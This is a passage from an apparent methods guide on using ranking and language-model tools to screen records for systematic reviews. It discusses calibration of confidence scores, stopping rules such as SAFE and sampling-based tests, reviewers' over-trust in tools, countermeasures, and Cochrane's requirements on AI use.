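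| Relevant records among the 100 | What this means for a score of 0.1 | Highest possible recall if the tool excludes all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Too high | 96% |
| 10 | About right | 80% |
| 25 | Too low | 50% |

Excluding a single record with a score of 0.1 may be reasonable. But even if the score is perfectly calibrated, excluding all 100 records would lose ten relevant studies, a fifth of the total, and these could easily include the invented heparin trial.

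If the range contains too many records to read, she can check a random sample, but she won't learn much from a small one. If 10% of the records are truly relevant, she would find no relevant studies in a sample of 20 about 12% of the time. In a sample of 100, she would usually find between 5 and 16, so a count of 8 or 13 would be no cause for concern.

Small differences in scores matter most at the bottom of the scale, where most of the records are. The tool in the earlier example rejected 3,962 records, of which two (0.05%) were relevant. If those records had calibrated scores averaging 0.01, about 40 of them would be relevant, and recall would be only about 20%. A tool that rounds scores to two decimal places would show 0.00 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

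Poor calibration does little harm if the clinician uses the tool only to rank records, because an error such as halving every score leaves the order unchanged. Poor calibration becomes dangerous when the clinician uses a cut-off to exclude records that nobody has read, because they may choose the cut-off by assuming the scores are accurate probabilities.

The confidence scores that language models give their own decisions are often poorly calibrated. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had eight models screen abstracts for two psychiatric reviews and rate their confidence in each decision from 0 to 1. They measured expected calibration error, which groups decisions by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct decisions, so a perfect score is zero. GPT-4o mini had an error of 0.51 in the smaller review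 and 0.68 in the larger one, compared with 0.08 and 0.06 for GPT-5, when judged against human decisions about which abstracts to send to full-text reading.

A tool can have a low calibration error and still miss most of the relevant studies, because the error is averaged over all records and most records are irrelevant. The program in the earlier example, which rejects every record, would have a calibration error of zero if it stated 99% confidence each time. In the larger review, GPT-5 selected only 138 (21%) of the 659 abstracts that the human reviewers had sent forward. Combining two models lowered the calibration error but did not fix this. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano together had an error between 0.05 and 0.08 in the same review, but found only 11–23% of the abstracts that had gone forward.

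The clinician should therefore check the excluded records separately. She also needs to know what the number beside each decision means. In OLIVER, it is the model's confidence in that decision, so 0.95 beside an exclusion means a 5% chance that the record is relevant. If she mistakes the number for the probability of relevance and sorts by it, the records excluded with the highest confidence will appear at the top of her list.

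## Deciding when to stop screening

Ranking the records reduces the clinician's reading only if she stops before the end of the list. Stopping excludes every record she hasn't read, and she can't tell from her list of accepted studies how many of those records are relevant.

Published estimates of work saved can hide the difficulty of deciding when to stop. An investigator who replays a finished review knows where the last relevant record is and can count everything after it as work saved. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, argue that researchers should claim work savings only if their study includes a stopping rule. They also note that version 6.4 of Cochrane's handbook did not recommend stopping early.

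Some review teams leave records unread, often without saying how they chose which ones. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews from Cochrane and two similar publishers. In 96 of them, software had excluded records that nobody read, and 57 of the 96 gave no criterion for the exclusions. Many had used Cochrane's classifier for recognising randomised trials, so the missing criterion was often a score cut-off rather than a stopping point in a ranked list.

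### What each rule assumes

The simplest rule is to read a fixed share of the records, such as 10% or half. This rule assumes that the program ranks records about equally well on every topic, and the stopping point stays the same whatever the clinician finds.

Another common rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant records, perhaps 50 or 100. This assumes that such a run means no relevant studies remain. In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) often saw relevant records stop appearing for a while, then resume when the program reached a new cluster of them. For example, a program that has learned from heparin trials could show a reviewer many irrelevant records before the first enoxaparin trial. According to *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening*, the same rule may stop a reviewer too early when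 the ranking is poor and too late when it is good.

A run of irrelevant records also doesn't show how many records are left. If 1% of the unread records are relevant, the next 50 would look much the same whether 400 or 4,000 remain, but stopping would miss 4 studies in the first case and 40 in the second.

A third approach is to estimate the number of relevant studies from a random sample at the start, then stop after finding, say, 95% of that number. The estimate is rarely accurate enough for this to work. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) works through a case with 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000. The rule would work as intended only 23% of the time. The reviewer would stop below 95% recall 48% of the time, and the other 29% of the time the estimate would be so high that she would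 read every record without reaching the target.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a statistical test on the unread records. The clinician reads in ranked order until relevant records become rare, then draws a random sample from the rest and calculates how many relevant studies could still be missing. The result depends on the sample being random and on the clinician recognising relevant records, but not on how well the program ranked the records.

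### What a sample can rule out

Suppose the clinician has read 1,000 of the 5,000 records in ranked order and found 48 relevant studies. She reads a random 300 of the remaining 4,000 and finds nothing. Each relevant study still in the pile had a 92.5% chance of escaping the sample. If *m* relevant studies remain, the chance that all of them escaped is about

(1 − 300/4000)^*m*.

For *m* = 38 this is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, up to about 38 studies may still be missing, so recall could be as low as 48/(48 + 38), or about 56%.

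This is a lower limit, and actual recall may be higher. If only two relevant studies remain, as in the earlier example, recall is 96%, and she would draw a sample with no relevant studies about 86% of the time. But her sample was too small to distinguish that situation from a much worse one.

Suppose a clinician has found 48 relevant studies and has 4,000 records left to screen. If three relevant studies remain among them, her recall is 48 out of 51, or 94%, so she has to rule out that possibility to be confident of 95% recall. The probability that a random sample of *n* records misses all three is about (1 − *n*/4000)³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a sample of about 2,500 records, all of which must be irrelevant.

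| Recall she wants to be confident of | Number of missing studies to rule out | Random sample needed, with no finds | Total read out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 39 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 80% | 13 | about 820 | about 1,820 |
| 90% | 6 | about 1,570 | about 2,570 |
| 95% | 3 | about 2,500 | about 3,500 |

If the reviewer finds one relevant study in the sample, the number of records she must read for 95% recall rises from about 2,500 to about 3,000. Her own mistakes also weaken the result. If she overlooks 13% of relevant records, as Gartlehner's volunteers did when screening alone, then finding none in a sample of 300 means that up to about 44 studies could be missing, instead of 38.

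Being certain of 95% recall requires checking many records when relevant studies are rare, because the target allows so few misses. If she had found 480 studies instead of 48, she could miss 25 and still meet the target. To rule out 26 missing studies, she would need a sample of only about 430 records with no relevant studies in it.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen saw the same contrast in real collections. In a software engineering review with 47 relevant records among 5,999, the program reached 95% recall quickly, but to confirm this the reviewer would have had to rule out that 3 relevant records remained among 5,029 unread ones. In a review of proton beam therapy with 240 relevant records, the equivalent figures were 13 among 3,369. Medical reviews typically end with fewer than 50 studies, so many clinicians will be closer to the first case, which takes more reading to confirm.

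They also tried a version of the test that treats the most recently screened records in the ranked order as a random sample. Across 21 collections, 17 of them medical, it missed the 95% target in about 1% of runs and saved 17% of the reading on average. True random sampling missed the target in about 3% of runs and saved 15%. The ranked-order version is safe as long as the records the program puts next are at least as likely to be relevant as those it leaves for later. That condition may not hold for a study with unusual vocabulary, and Sung and colleagues found some included studies close to the bottom of GPT-5's rankings.

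### The SAFE procedure

SAFE combines several simple rules so that a team doesn't rely on any one of them. Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, developed it with feedback from 26 information specialists, data scientists and users of screening tools. It has four phases:

1. The team screens a random set of records, for example 1% of the total, and continues until it has found at least one relevant record. The share of relevant records gives a rough estimate of the total.
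2. The team uses active learning with a simple model. It stops when it has found all the key papers that experts named beforehand, read at least twice the estimated number of relevant records, read at least 10% of the collection, and seen no relevant record among the last 50.
3. A different kind of model, trained on the marks so far, ranks the unread records again. The team reads until it has seen another 50 irrelevant records in a row.
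4. A second person rechecks the records the team rejected, starting with those a model considers most likely to be relevant, and stops after 50 in a row without a mistake.

Switching models addresses a weakness of the run rule, since a study that one model ranks low because of its wording may rank higher with another. The last phase catches human errors, which the stopping rules above do not account for.

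The conditions in the second phase are less demanding than they look, because the 10% minimum exceeds the number based on the estimate whenever the estimated share of relevant records is below 5%. Suppose the team finds its first relevant record after reading 100 of the 5,000. It would estimate 50 relevant records in total and have to read at least twice that many, or 100, but the 10% minimum already requires 500.

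Finding every key paper is also weak evidence. If recall were only 80%, a team would still find all of five randomly chosen relevant papers about a third of the time, and experts' favourites are probably easier to find than most. The run of 50 irrelevant records would not rule out even 200 missing studies if it were a random sample of the 4,000 unread records in the worked example. Records from the top of the ranking are stronger evidence than a random sample, but a team can't tell how much stronger without knowing how good the ranking is.

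Boetje and van de Schoot describe their numbers as examples and advise a longer run in medicine. They did not compare SAFE with other stopping rules. Teams may still treat SAFE as a guarantee. *The AI risk repository* describes the four conditions as aiming for 95% sensitivity, although none of them measures sensitivity. The repository's team left 9,343 of its 17,288 records unread.

### How the rules performed

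In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) tested three of these rules in 35,000 simulated screenings with ASReview. They replayed five finished reviews, four of them medical, and started each run with a random sample of 1% to 30% of the records. A rule passed only if reviewers following it would have found every relevant study.

| Review topic | Records | Relevant | Share read to reach the last relevant study, average (range) | Longest run of irrelevant records before another find, average |
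|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vessel disease and dementia | 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% (0.1–4.4%) | about 100 |
| Software faults | 8,793 | 104 | 13.0% (1.8–22.4%) | about 840 |
| Treatment decisions of older adults with cancer | 1,970 | 33 | 38.2% (6.3–53.3%) | about 450 |
| Treatments for Wilson disease | 2,873 | 26 | 43.1% (4.2–60.1%) | about 900 |
| The haemophilia drug emicizumab | 975 | 74 | 76.9% (18.9–94.5%) | about 140 |

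All three stopping rules failed. No fixed share of records suited every review. Screening 5% would have been enough for the dementia review, but screening even half would have missed studies in some simulations of the three reviews at the bottom of the table. Stopping after a set number of irrelevant records in a row did worst on Wilson disease, where a clinician would have had to screen about 900 irrelevant records on average to be sure of reaching the next relevant one. A limit of 50 is shorter than the average longest run of irrelevant records in all five reviews. Estimating the total number of relevant studies from the starting sample worked in only 2% of simulations. The estimate was too high in about 40%, and in the other 58% the rule missed at least one study, with 84 missed in one simulation.

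The possible savings are smaller than the table suggests. The reported shares of records read apparently exclude the starting sample, since the dementia review's share never exceeds 4.4% even though some runs began with 30% of its records. Requiring every study to be found is also a very strict test, and Kempny and colleagues did not measure the average recall each rule achieved. They used ASReview 1.6.1, which is older than the current version. A better ranking would probably shorten the runs, but the clinician still wouldn't know which relevant study was the last.

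Repke and colleagues compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections, using rankings from a mixture of models. With a recall target of 95%, stopping based on an estimate from an initial random sample missed the target in 51% of simulations. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records gave an average recall of 34%, but that average covers many different run lengths. Recall was close to zero in at least a tenth of cases, which suggests that the rule sometimes stopped screening during the initial random sample, before ranking began. A sensible clinician would not apply the rule at that stage, so the average probably understates how well it works.

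In the comparison by Repke and colleagues, only the test by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen never stopped before reaching its target. This caution meant that, at the 95% target, reviewers who had already reached that recall still had to read an average of 34% of the remaining records. Müller-Hansen is one of Repke's co-authors, so an independent repeat would be useful. The comparison did not test SAFE, and it excluded collections with fewer than 1,000 records or less than 1% relevant records. Collections with so few relevant records include some of the hardest medical searches.

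Another promising method adapts a technique for counting wild animals. It runs several models independently and uses the overlap between the relevant records they find to estimate how many remain unseen. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports an average recall of 95.9% with a 95% target. Because the average is so close to the target, many individual reviews could still fall below it.

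A stopping rule of the kind clinicians are likely to use did worse in a test with a real screener. In *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, Steijger, Thissen and colleagues (2026) used 4,690 records from a review of how AI can support people with dementia. The original review's main screener screened the records again with two ASReview models, reading at least 10% of them and then stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. He took 4.3 hours with one model and 5.5 with the other, compared with 19 hours by hand, but found only 16 and 21, respectively, of the 30 studies in the original review.

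The stopping rule may not have caused all of those losses. With the first model, the screener accepted only 78 records, compared with 283 in the original screening, so he may have seen some of the missing studies and rejected them. The investigators also used SAFE without its key papers, its change of model within one screening or its final check. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on the 10% minimum and the run of 50 alone, but it doesn't show how well the full procedure works.

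### What the screen should show

To make an informed decision about stopping, the clinician needs to see on screen a curve of relevant studies found against records read, an estimate of recall with its uncertainty, and the number of unread records. The curve rises steeply while the ranking is working and flattens when new relevant studies become rare. The experts who advised on SAFE liked the curve but thought it too imprecise to use on its own. A flat stretch may be the end of the relevant studies or a pause before the next cluster, so the curve is better for deciding when to start sampling than when to stop.

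The estimate of recall should come with its lower limit. In the worked example, the sample contained nothing relevant, so "estimated recall 100%" would be defensible, but it would badly mislead her. "48 found, up to 38 may be missing, recall at least 56% (95% confidence)" would be much more useful. The display should also include the number of unread records, both to show her how many she is about to exclude and because the same rate of finds can mean 4 missing studies or 40, depending on how many records are unread. EpistAid's users had no such figures, and many stopped while most of the relevant studies were still missing.

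Few tools provide all this. Repke and colleagues report that, of five major platforms that rank records (Covidence, EPPI-Reviewer, NACSOS, Abstrackr and Rayyan), only NACSOS, which Repke helps develop, includes a statistical stopping test. Some popular platforms don't give users the information needed to run a test elsewhere. If the clinician can export her unread records, she can draw a random sample from them in a spreadsheet and use the formula above.

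### When a lower target is defensible

A rapid review simplifies some of the usual steps to give an answer in time for a decision. Callaghan and colleagues accept that such a review may aim for lower recall or lower confidence. They advise relaxing the target of a reliable rule rather than switching to an unreliable rule because it saves more work. In the worked example, lowering the recall target from 95% to 80% cuts the total reading from about 3,500 records to 1,820. Actual recall may be much higher than the target. With a target of 80%, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test reached an average recall of 98% in simulations by Repke and colleagues.

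A lower target is easiest to defend when many studies address the same outcome and the clinician needs only a rough answer. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stopped screening when the evidence seemed to settle a yes-or-no question about a diagnostic test. One question was whether the test detects more than 75% of people with the disease. The program recalculated the combined estimate after each relevant study and stopped when the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above or entirely below 75%.

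Across 135 outcomes, this rule found on average only 42% of the relevant studies but gave the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time. For a similar question about false alarms, it found 31% of the studies and gave the same answer 97% of the time. That might be good enough for a provisional decision about a cheap test. But on the first question, the answer still differed for about 10 of the 135 outcomes, and Fletcher and Stevenson warn that estimates from a few small studies are unstable.

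Stopping once the main result is clear is much harder to justify for a rare side effect or for patients whom few trials include, because the only trial that covers them could be missed. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends monitoring several criteria and stopping only when all are met, including any for subgroups that matter to the review. It also advises teams to set the acceptable error in the protocol. This prevents a clinician from accepting more error partway through screening because she is tired of reading.

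## Keeping reviewers from trusting the tool too little or too much

A clinician has calibrated trust in a screening tool if her trust matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. If she trusts it too little, she repeats its work or never uses it, and if she trusts it too much, she passes over relevant studies because the tool did. The early literature is mostly about distrust, but over-trust is probably the more serious problem now, since the review can end up without those studies.

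### Why reviewers held back

In 2019, few review teams let a program make screening decisions, although researchers had been testing the idea for more than a decade. *A question of trust* (O'Connor, Tsafnat and colleagues, 2019) proposed four reasons: reviewers might mistrust the tools, struggle to fit them into their way of working, doubt that the tools could do the job, or not know that they existed. O'Connor and colleagues drew these hypotheses partly from a general theory of how innovations spread and did not survey reviewers.

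O'Connor and colleagues argued that a team could sensibly refuse a tool it believes to be accurate if it expects a journal editor or grant panel to object to its methods, because it may lose more from a rejection than it gains from faster screening. They therefore thought that accuracy studies would not be enough and that well-known teams would have to use the tools first. They also cited an analysis of 33 studies of automated screening, none of which reported everything another team would need to repeat the experiment.

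Teams still have some reason to worry about how others will judge them. Abogunrin, Liu and Higuchi Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, found 111 health reviews that reported using AI, most often to screen titles and abstracts. Using ROBIS, a standard checklist for bias in systematic reviews, they rated 46% as having a high risk of bias. They had expected poor ratings because ROBIS requires at least two human reviewers at several steps, and many of these reviews had replaced one or more of them with a program. A clinician who uses a tool as her second screener may therefore have her review rated worse even if she misses no studies.

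Gates, Guitard and colleagues (2019), in *Performance and usability of machine learning for screening in systematic reviews*, studied distrust more directly. Eight research staff, all experienced in systematic reviews but new or nearly new to such tools, tried three of them. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, where 70 is acceptable, the median scores were 79 for Abstrackr, 64 for DistillerSR and 31 for RobotAnalyst. Trustworthiness was one of six qualities that mattered to participants, and they seem to have judged it largely by how smoothly the software ran. Most found DistillerSR the most reliable, citing its professional look, fast server and few error messages. Most did not trust RobotAnalyst because of its glitches.

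Gates and colleagues also simulated how the three tools would have performed on three finished reviews after training on 200 records (300 in one case). If the tools had excluded records on their own, Abstrackr would have missed a median of 5% of the included studies, RobotAnalyst 70%, and DistillerSR, which had seemed the most reliable to its users, 97%. The simulation used old versions on default settings with little training, so these figures don't show how well current products perform. But clinicians can still mistake a polished screen and fast replies for evidence of good recall.

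Scott, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review automation tools improve efficiency*, surveyed 253 systematic reviewers, guideline developers and assessors of health technology. Of these, 89% had used automation tools, most often for screening. The most popular tools were Covidence, which teams can use simply to organise their screening, and RevMan, Cochrane's program for preparing reviews. Many respondents may therefore never have let a program rank or reject a record, so the 89% figure doesn't show that machine screening was widely accepted.

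In the survey, 51% of respondents reported "lack of knowledge", the most common barrier. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, interpret this as not knowing how well a tool performs. It could also mean not knowing how to use one, since 72% of respondents had taught themselves. Tahmasebi and colleagues are setting up a Cochrane project called CESAR to provide better evidence on performance. It will compare several tools against a shared control group, and the team can add or drop tools as results come in.

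### Trust after using a tool

Using a tool can increase trust in it. At the event described in *Screenathon 2.0*, 27 experts screened records ranked by ASReview, and 13 answered questions about it on the last day. Seven preferred AI-aided screening, four preferred the group event, and one preferred traditional screening. Their average trust in AI-assisted reviewing rose from 67.7 to 78.5 out of 100, but they gave both ratings after the event, so the first depends on their memory of their earlier opinion.

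Eight participants had also attended an earlier event, where people screened every record and the program didn't reorder the records as they worked. Four of them preferred the earlier event, two preferred the new one and two had no preference. The group was small and the organisers included developers of ASReview, so this is weak evidence that reviewers in general prefer machine help.

Participants gave these ratings before the organisers had finished checking the results. In the following weeks, the organisers screened further down each list and found 11 more eligible studies, then rechecked rejected records and found another 17, for a total of 28, or about 13% of the final 221. Some of the 11 may not have been mistakes, because several teams had not finished screening when the event ended. But participants had come to trust the method more without knowing how many studies they had missed,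 so their higher trust may not have been better calibrated.

### When people stop checking

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) looked for over-trust among users of CoSLR, a system in which language models help plan a review and then write summaries and a report. The work stops at three points until the user approves it. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two (35%) rated their trust 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 chose 1 or 2.

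Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept the output unchecked. That goes somewhat beyond the data, because people who say they trust a summary may still check it before publishing. In addition, the question was about summaries and reports, not screening. CoSLR leaves the choice of papers to the user, so nobody rated a machine's decision to exclude a study. None of the participants had completed a review, yet those who trusted the output more also expected to save more time, which suggests that some were simply enthusiastic about AI.

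The study is more useful for what it suggests about checkpoint design. A user can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single confirmation, without checking anything. A screening tool with a button to confirm all exclusions has the same weakness. In the earlier example of 5,000 records, a clinician could approve 3,962 exclusions with one click, and the log would record them all as approved by a person.

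### Experiments from other tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. To measure it, researchers give people some wrong suggestions and count how often people accept them. Researchers do not appear to have published such an experiment with people screening studies for a review, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of 40 simulated AI suggestions, 12 of which were wrong.

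| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, though experience gave some protection. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so if correct suggestions helped them, it overstates the harm from wrong ones.

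The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked a program's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Annotation resembles screening more than mammography does, since annotators and screeners both make many small, repetitive decisions about whether a label is right. But the participants were not clinicians judging whether a study met a review's criteria.

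Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. In another study, of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. A clinician who reads only the records a program selects might similarly lose practice at recognising difficult ones.

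Machine help can also improve people's performance on rare targets. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Because the trial took place in a real screening programme, it is stronger evidence than a simulated experiment. These overall results do not show how often the radiologists followed the program when it was wrong.

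Two other studies come closer to the work of a review team. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised study with systematic reviewers, but the reviewers were assessing bias in trials already selected, and the investigators aimed to measure time and usability. The film experiment by Qu and colleagues resembled screening in form, and people in it accepted most of the wrong suggestions.

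### Why screening may be worse

A screening tool's errors are very unevenly spread. In the earlier example, 95% of the records it passes on are irrelevant, but only about one in 2,000 of those it rejects is relevant. A clinician who reads all the records will soon notice that its suggestions to include are usually wrong and its suggestions to exclude are almost always right.

After hundreds of irrelevant suggestions, a reviewer may dismiss a relevant one too quickly, as people do with an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. And after hundreds of correct rejections, she may hardly read the abstracts the tool has rejected. The same reviewer can therefore trust the tool's suggestions too little and its rejections too much, so one overall rating of trust, like the one in *Screenathon 2.0*, can't show whether her trust is well calibrated.

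In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had plenty of reason to be suspicious. But a clinician screening the results of a large search might go all day without seeing a wrong rejection. She also makes thousands of decisions, most in under a minute, and has little time to reconsider each one.

A reviewer screening studies also gets almost no feedback. When a breast screening programme misses a cancer, the woman may develop symptoms before her next appointment, and doctors can then trace the miss. In the MASAI trial, this happened to 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. When a reviewer misses a study, nothing comparable happens to reveal the mistake. These differences probably make over-trust more likely in study screening, but nobody knows by how much.

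Updates can also make users misjudge a tool. Islam and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others showing that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily help the person and the machine perform better together, because the update may not match what the user has learned to expect. For example, a clinician may know that her tool tends to miss trials with vague abstracts, so she checks those herself. If a new version handles vague abstracts well but misses trials with unusual drug names, she will still be checking the vague abstracts instead of the trials the tool now misses.

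### How a record's rank can sway the decision

A tool can influence a clinician without suggesting any decision. Among the disadvantages of AI tools in published reviews, Abogunrin and colleagues list a concern about rank-order bias, where a record's position affects whether the reviewer includes it. They give no measurement of its size.

A clinician who knows that the program ranks promising records first could easily let a record's position influence her judgment. She may give a vague abstract the benefit of the doubt at position 20 but reject the same abstract at position 2,000, where she expects nothing relevant and is probably more tired.

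The reviewer's reading is supposed to catch the program's mistakes. Taking the rank into account can undermine this, even though high-ranked records are more likely to be relevant. If she rejects a relevant study partly because the program ranked it low, she repeats the program's mistake.

Rank-order bias can also make a reviewer stop too soon. Suppose she plans to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row, and a relevant study appears after 30. If she wrongly rejects it, her count rises to 31 instead of returning to zero, so she stops after 19 more rejections and misses every relevant study further down. In active learning, her mistake also affects the ranking.

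A team could reduce the bias by hiding the scores and shuffling the records within each batch of, say, 200. The clinician would still read the most promising batch first, and shuffling would not add records to read. But the program could reorder the list only between batches, so its ranking would improve more slowly. This remedy also needs testing.

### Countermeasures and their cost

The table shows the estimated reading time each countermeasure would require in the example of 5,000 records, using the earlier figure of 0.9 minutes per abstract. Gates and colleagues assumed 0.5 minutes, which would cut these times by almost half.

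| Countermeasure | Extra work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the suggestion | Rereading up to 990 records that the clinician rejected and the tool passed | Up to 15 hours |
| Plant known relevant records | Reading 29 more abstracts | About 26 minutes, plus a colleague's time to find and insert them |
| Have a second person screen a random tenth blind | Reading 500 abstracts | 7.5 hours, plus settling disagreements |
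| Audit a random tenth of the tool's exclusions | Reading 396 abstracts | 6 hours |
| Audit the 200 exclusions likeliest to be wrong | Reading 200 abstracts | 3 hours |
| Give a reason for every decision | 10 seconds for each of 5,000 records | 14 hours |

If the tool reveals its suggestion only after the clinician has marked a record, the suggestion can't influence her first decision. Islam and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others on "cognitive forcing", making people think before they can accept a machine's advice. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people rated such interfaces as less useful, which may explain why a tool that shows its suggestion at once is easier to sell.

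A second simulation by Gates and colleagues provides indirect evidence from screening. It combined each tool's predictions with the decisions of a reviewer who had read every record without seeing the predictions. Alone, the reviewer would have missed 3 of the 127 studies in a review of antipsychotic drugs and 10 of the 137 in a review of bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants. The benefit of adding predictions depended heavily on the tool. Abstrackr correctly flagged 1 of the 3 missed studies and 9 of the 10, RobotAnalyst flagged none of the 3 and 4 of the 10, and DistillerSR flagged none in either review.

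The main drawback is that she has to read every record herself, which takes 75 hours in the example. If she is using the tool as a second reviewer, she would do that anyway. She spends the extra time rereading records where she and the tool disagree, and she can reduce it by rereading only those the tool scored highest.

**Planted records.** A colleague can add studies that are known to meet the criteria and count how many the clinician accepts. She should know that some records are planted, but not which ones. To test for over-trust, the colleague should put some of them low in the ranking or label them "exclude". Planted records give her feedback that screening otherwise lacks, and they may keep her alert. The method doesn't seem to have been tested in screening, so its effect on automation bias is unknown.

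A handful of planted records is too few, because a clinician who overlooks 13% of relevant studies would still accept ten out of ten planted ones about a quarter of the time. If she accepts 29 out of 29, the team can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 10% of records like them. But 29 suitable studies may be hard to find when the whole review will probably include fewer than 50. Studies from an older review of a similar question might work, as long as she doesn't recognise them. The team also has to keep the planted records out of the final count and the program's training.

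In **blind double screening**, a second person screens a sample of the records without seeing the first person's decisions or the tool's. People make enough mistakes to justify this. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, 85 people made 329,332 decisions for 25 reviews, and about 11% were wrong, counting both wrong inclusions and missed studies. The rate ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the clinical area and the type of question.

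A random sample is better at showing whether two people understand the criteria the same way than at revealing missed studies. In the example, 500 records would contain only about five relevant ones, and a clinician who overlooks 13% of relevant records would find all five about half the time. The team can learn more from the same sample by showing her the tool's suggestions for a random half of the records and hiding them for the rest. If she agrees with the tool much more often when she can see its suggestions, they are influencing her. This comparison adds no reading and would help fill a gap in the research.

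**Auditing exclusions** means rereading records that the tool or the clinician has rejected. The organisers of *Screenathon 2.0* recovered 17 studies this way, which is the best direct evidence that it can work. They stopped rechecking a topic after 20 irrelevant records in a row. The quality check took about six weeks, mostly because they were trying out several methods. Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, also used machine learning to reduce human screening errors in a review of animal studies.

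An auditor who starts with the exclusions that seem most likely to be wrong will usually find more mistakes per hour, but a study that the program misjudged badly will still be at the bottom of her list. A random sample avoids this problem, but a sample of one-tenth of the exclusions would probably include neither of the two missed studies in the example. With either method, the auditor may agree too readily if she knows that every record was rejected. Mixing in some accepted records would make her judge each one for herself.

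Islam and colleagues suggest saving the most demanding checkpoints for decisions where an error matters most, including whether to include or exclude a study. The user might have to open the source or confirm a specific claim before continuing. They did not test the suggestion. In screening, the tool could require the clinician to give a reason for excluding a record by choosing the criterion it fails.

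The annotation experiment suggests that asking for a reason only when the clinician overrules the tool can backfire, because agreeing becomes the easier choice and she may let more errors through. Asking every time avoids this but adds about 14 hours, and after a few hundred records she may choose the first reason on the menu without thinking. It would take less time to ask whenever she disagrees and for a random one in 20 of the rejections she agrees with. In the example, giving reasons for those agreed rejections would add about half an hour, and she wouldn't know in advance which ones she would have to justify.

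## Testing the tool, recording its use and answering for the result

A clinician who lets a program reject records may have to defend that decision to an editor, and later to doctors who rely on the review. Several publishers of systematic reviews have now written down what they expect in such cases.

### What the main bodies require

In autumn 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence agreed a common position on AI in evidence reviews. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane*. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity. They remain responsible for the result and for the decision to use AI, and must keep the tool under human oversight. They must also report any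 use that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible.

The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a separate set of three guidance papers. Cochrane (2026) reports that the current version, the fourth, came out in March 2026. The third paper grades each use of AI, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz grade any use of AI in screening as "requires validation within the review". Under the definition Cochrane quotes, a team may use the tool's output if it evaluates the tool within the review and finds its performance adequate, for example comparable to that of humans.

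In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng gives users of language models a choice between validating the tool in this way and having people verify its output. But verification typically means a person reads all of the output. In the earlier example of 5,000 records, somebody would have to read the 3,962 the tool rejected, so the team would save little work. A team that wants to leave rejected records unread therefore has to validate the tool.

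| Document | Status | Main demand on machine screening |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | A condition for authors who publish with the four organisations; advice for everyone else | Justify the tool, oversee it and report its use |
| RAISE, version 4 | Guidance, which the four organisations tell their authors to follow | Validate the tool within the review |
| MECIR C39 | Mandatory for Cochrane reviews of treatments | Two people decide independently whether each study is eligible |
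| PRISMA 2020 | A reporting standard, binding where a journal requires it | Report automation tools and count their exclusions separately |

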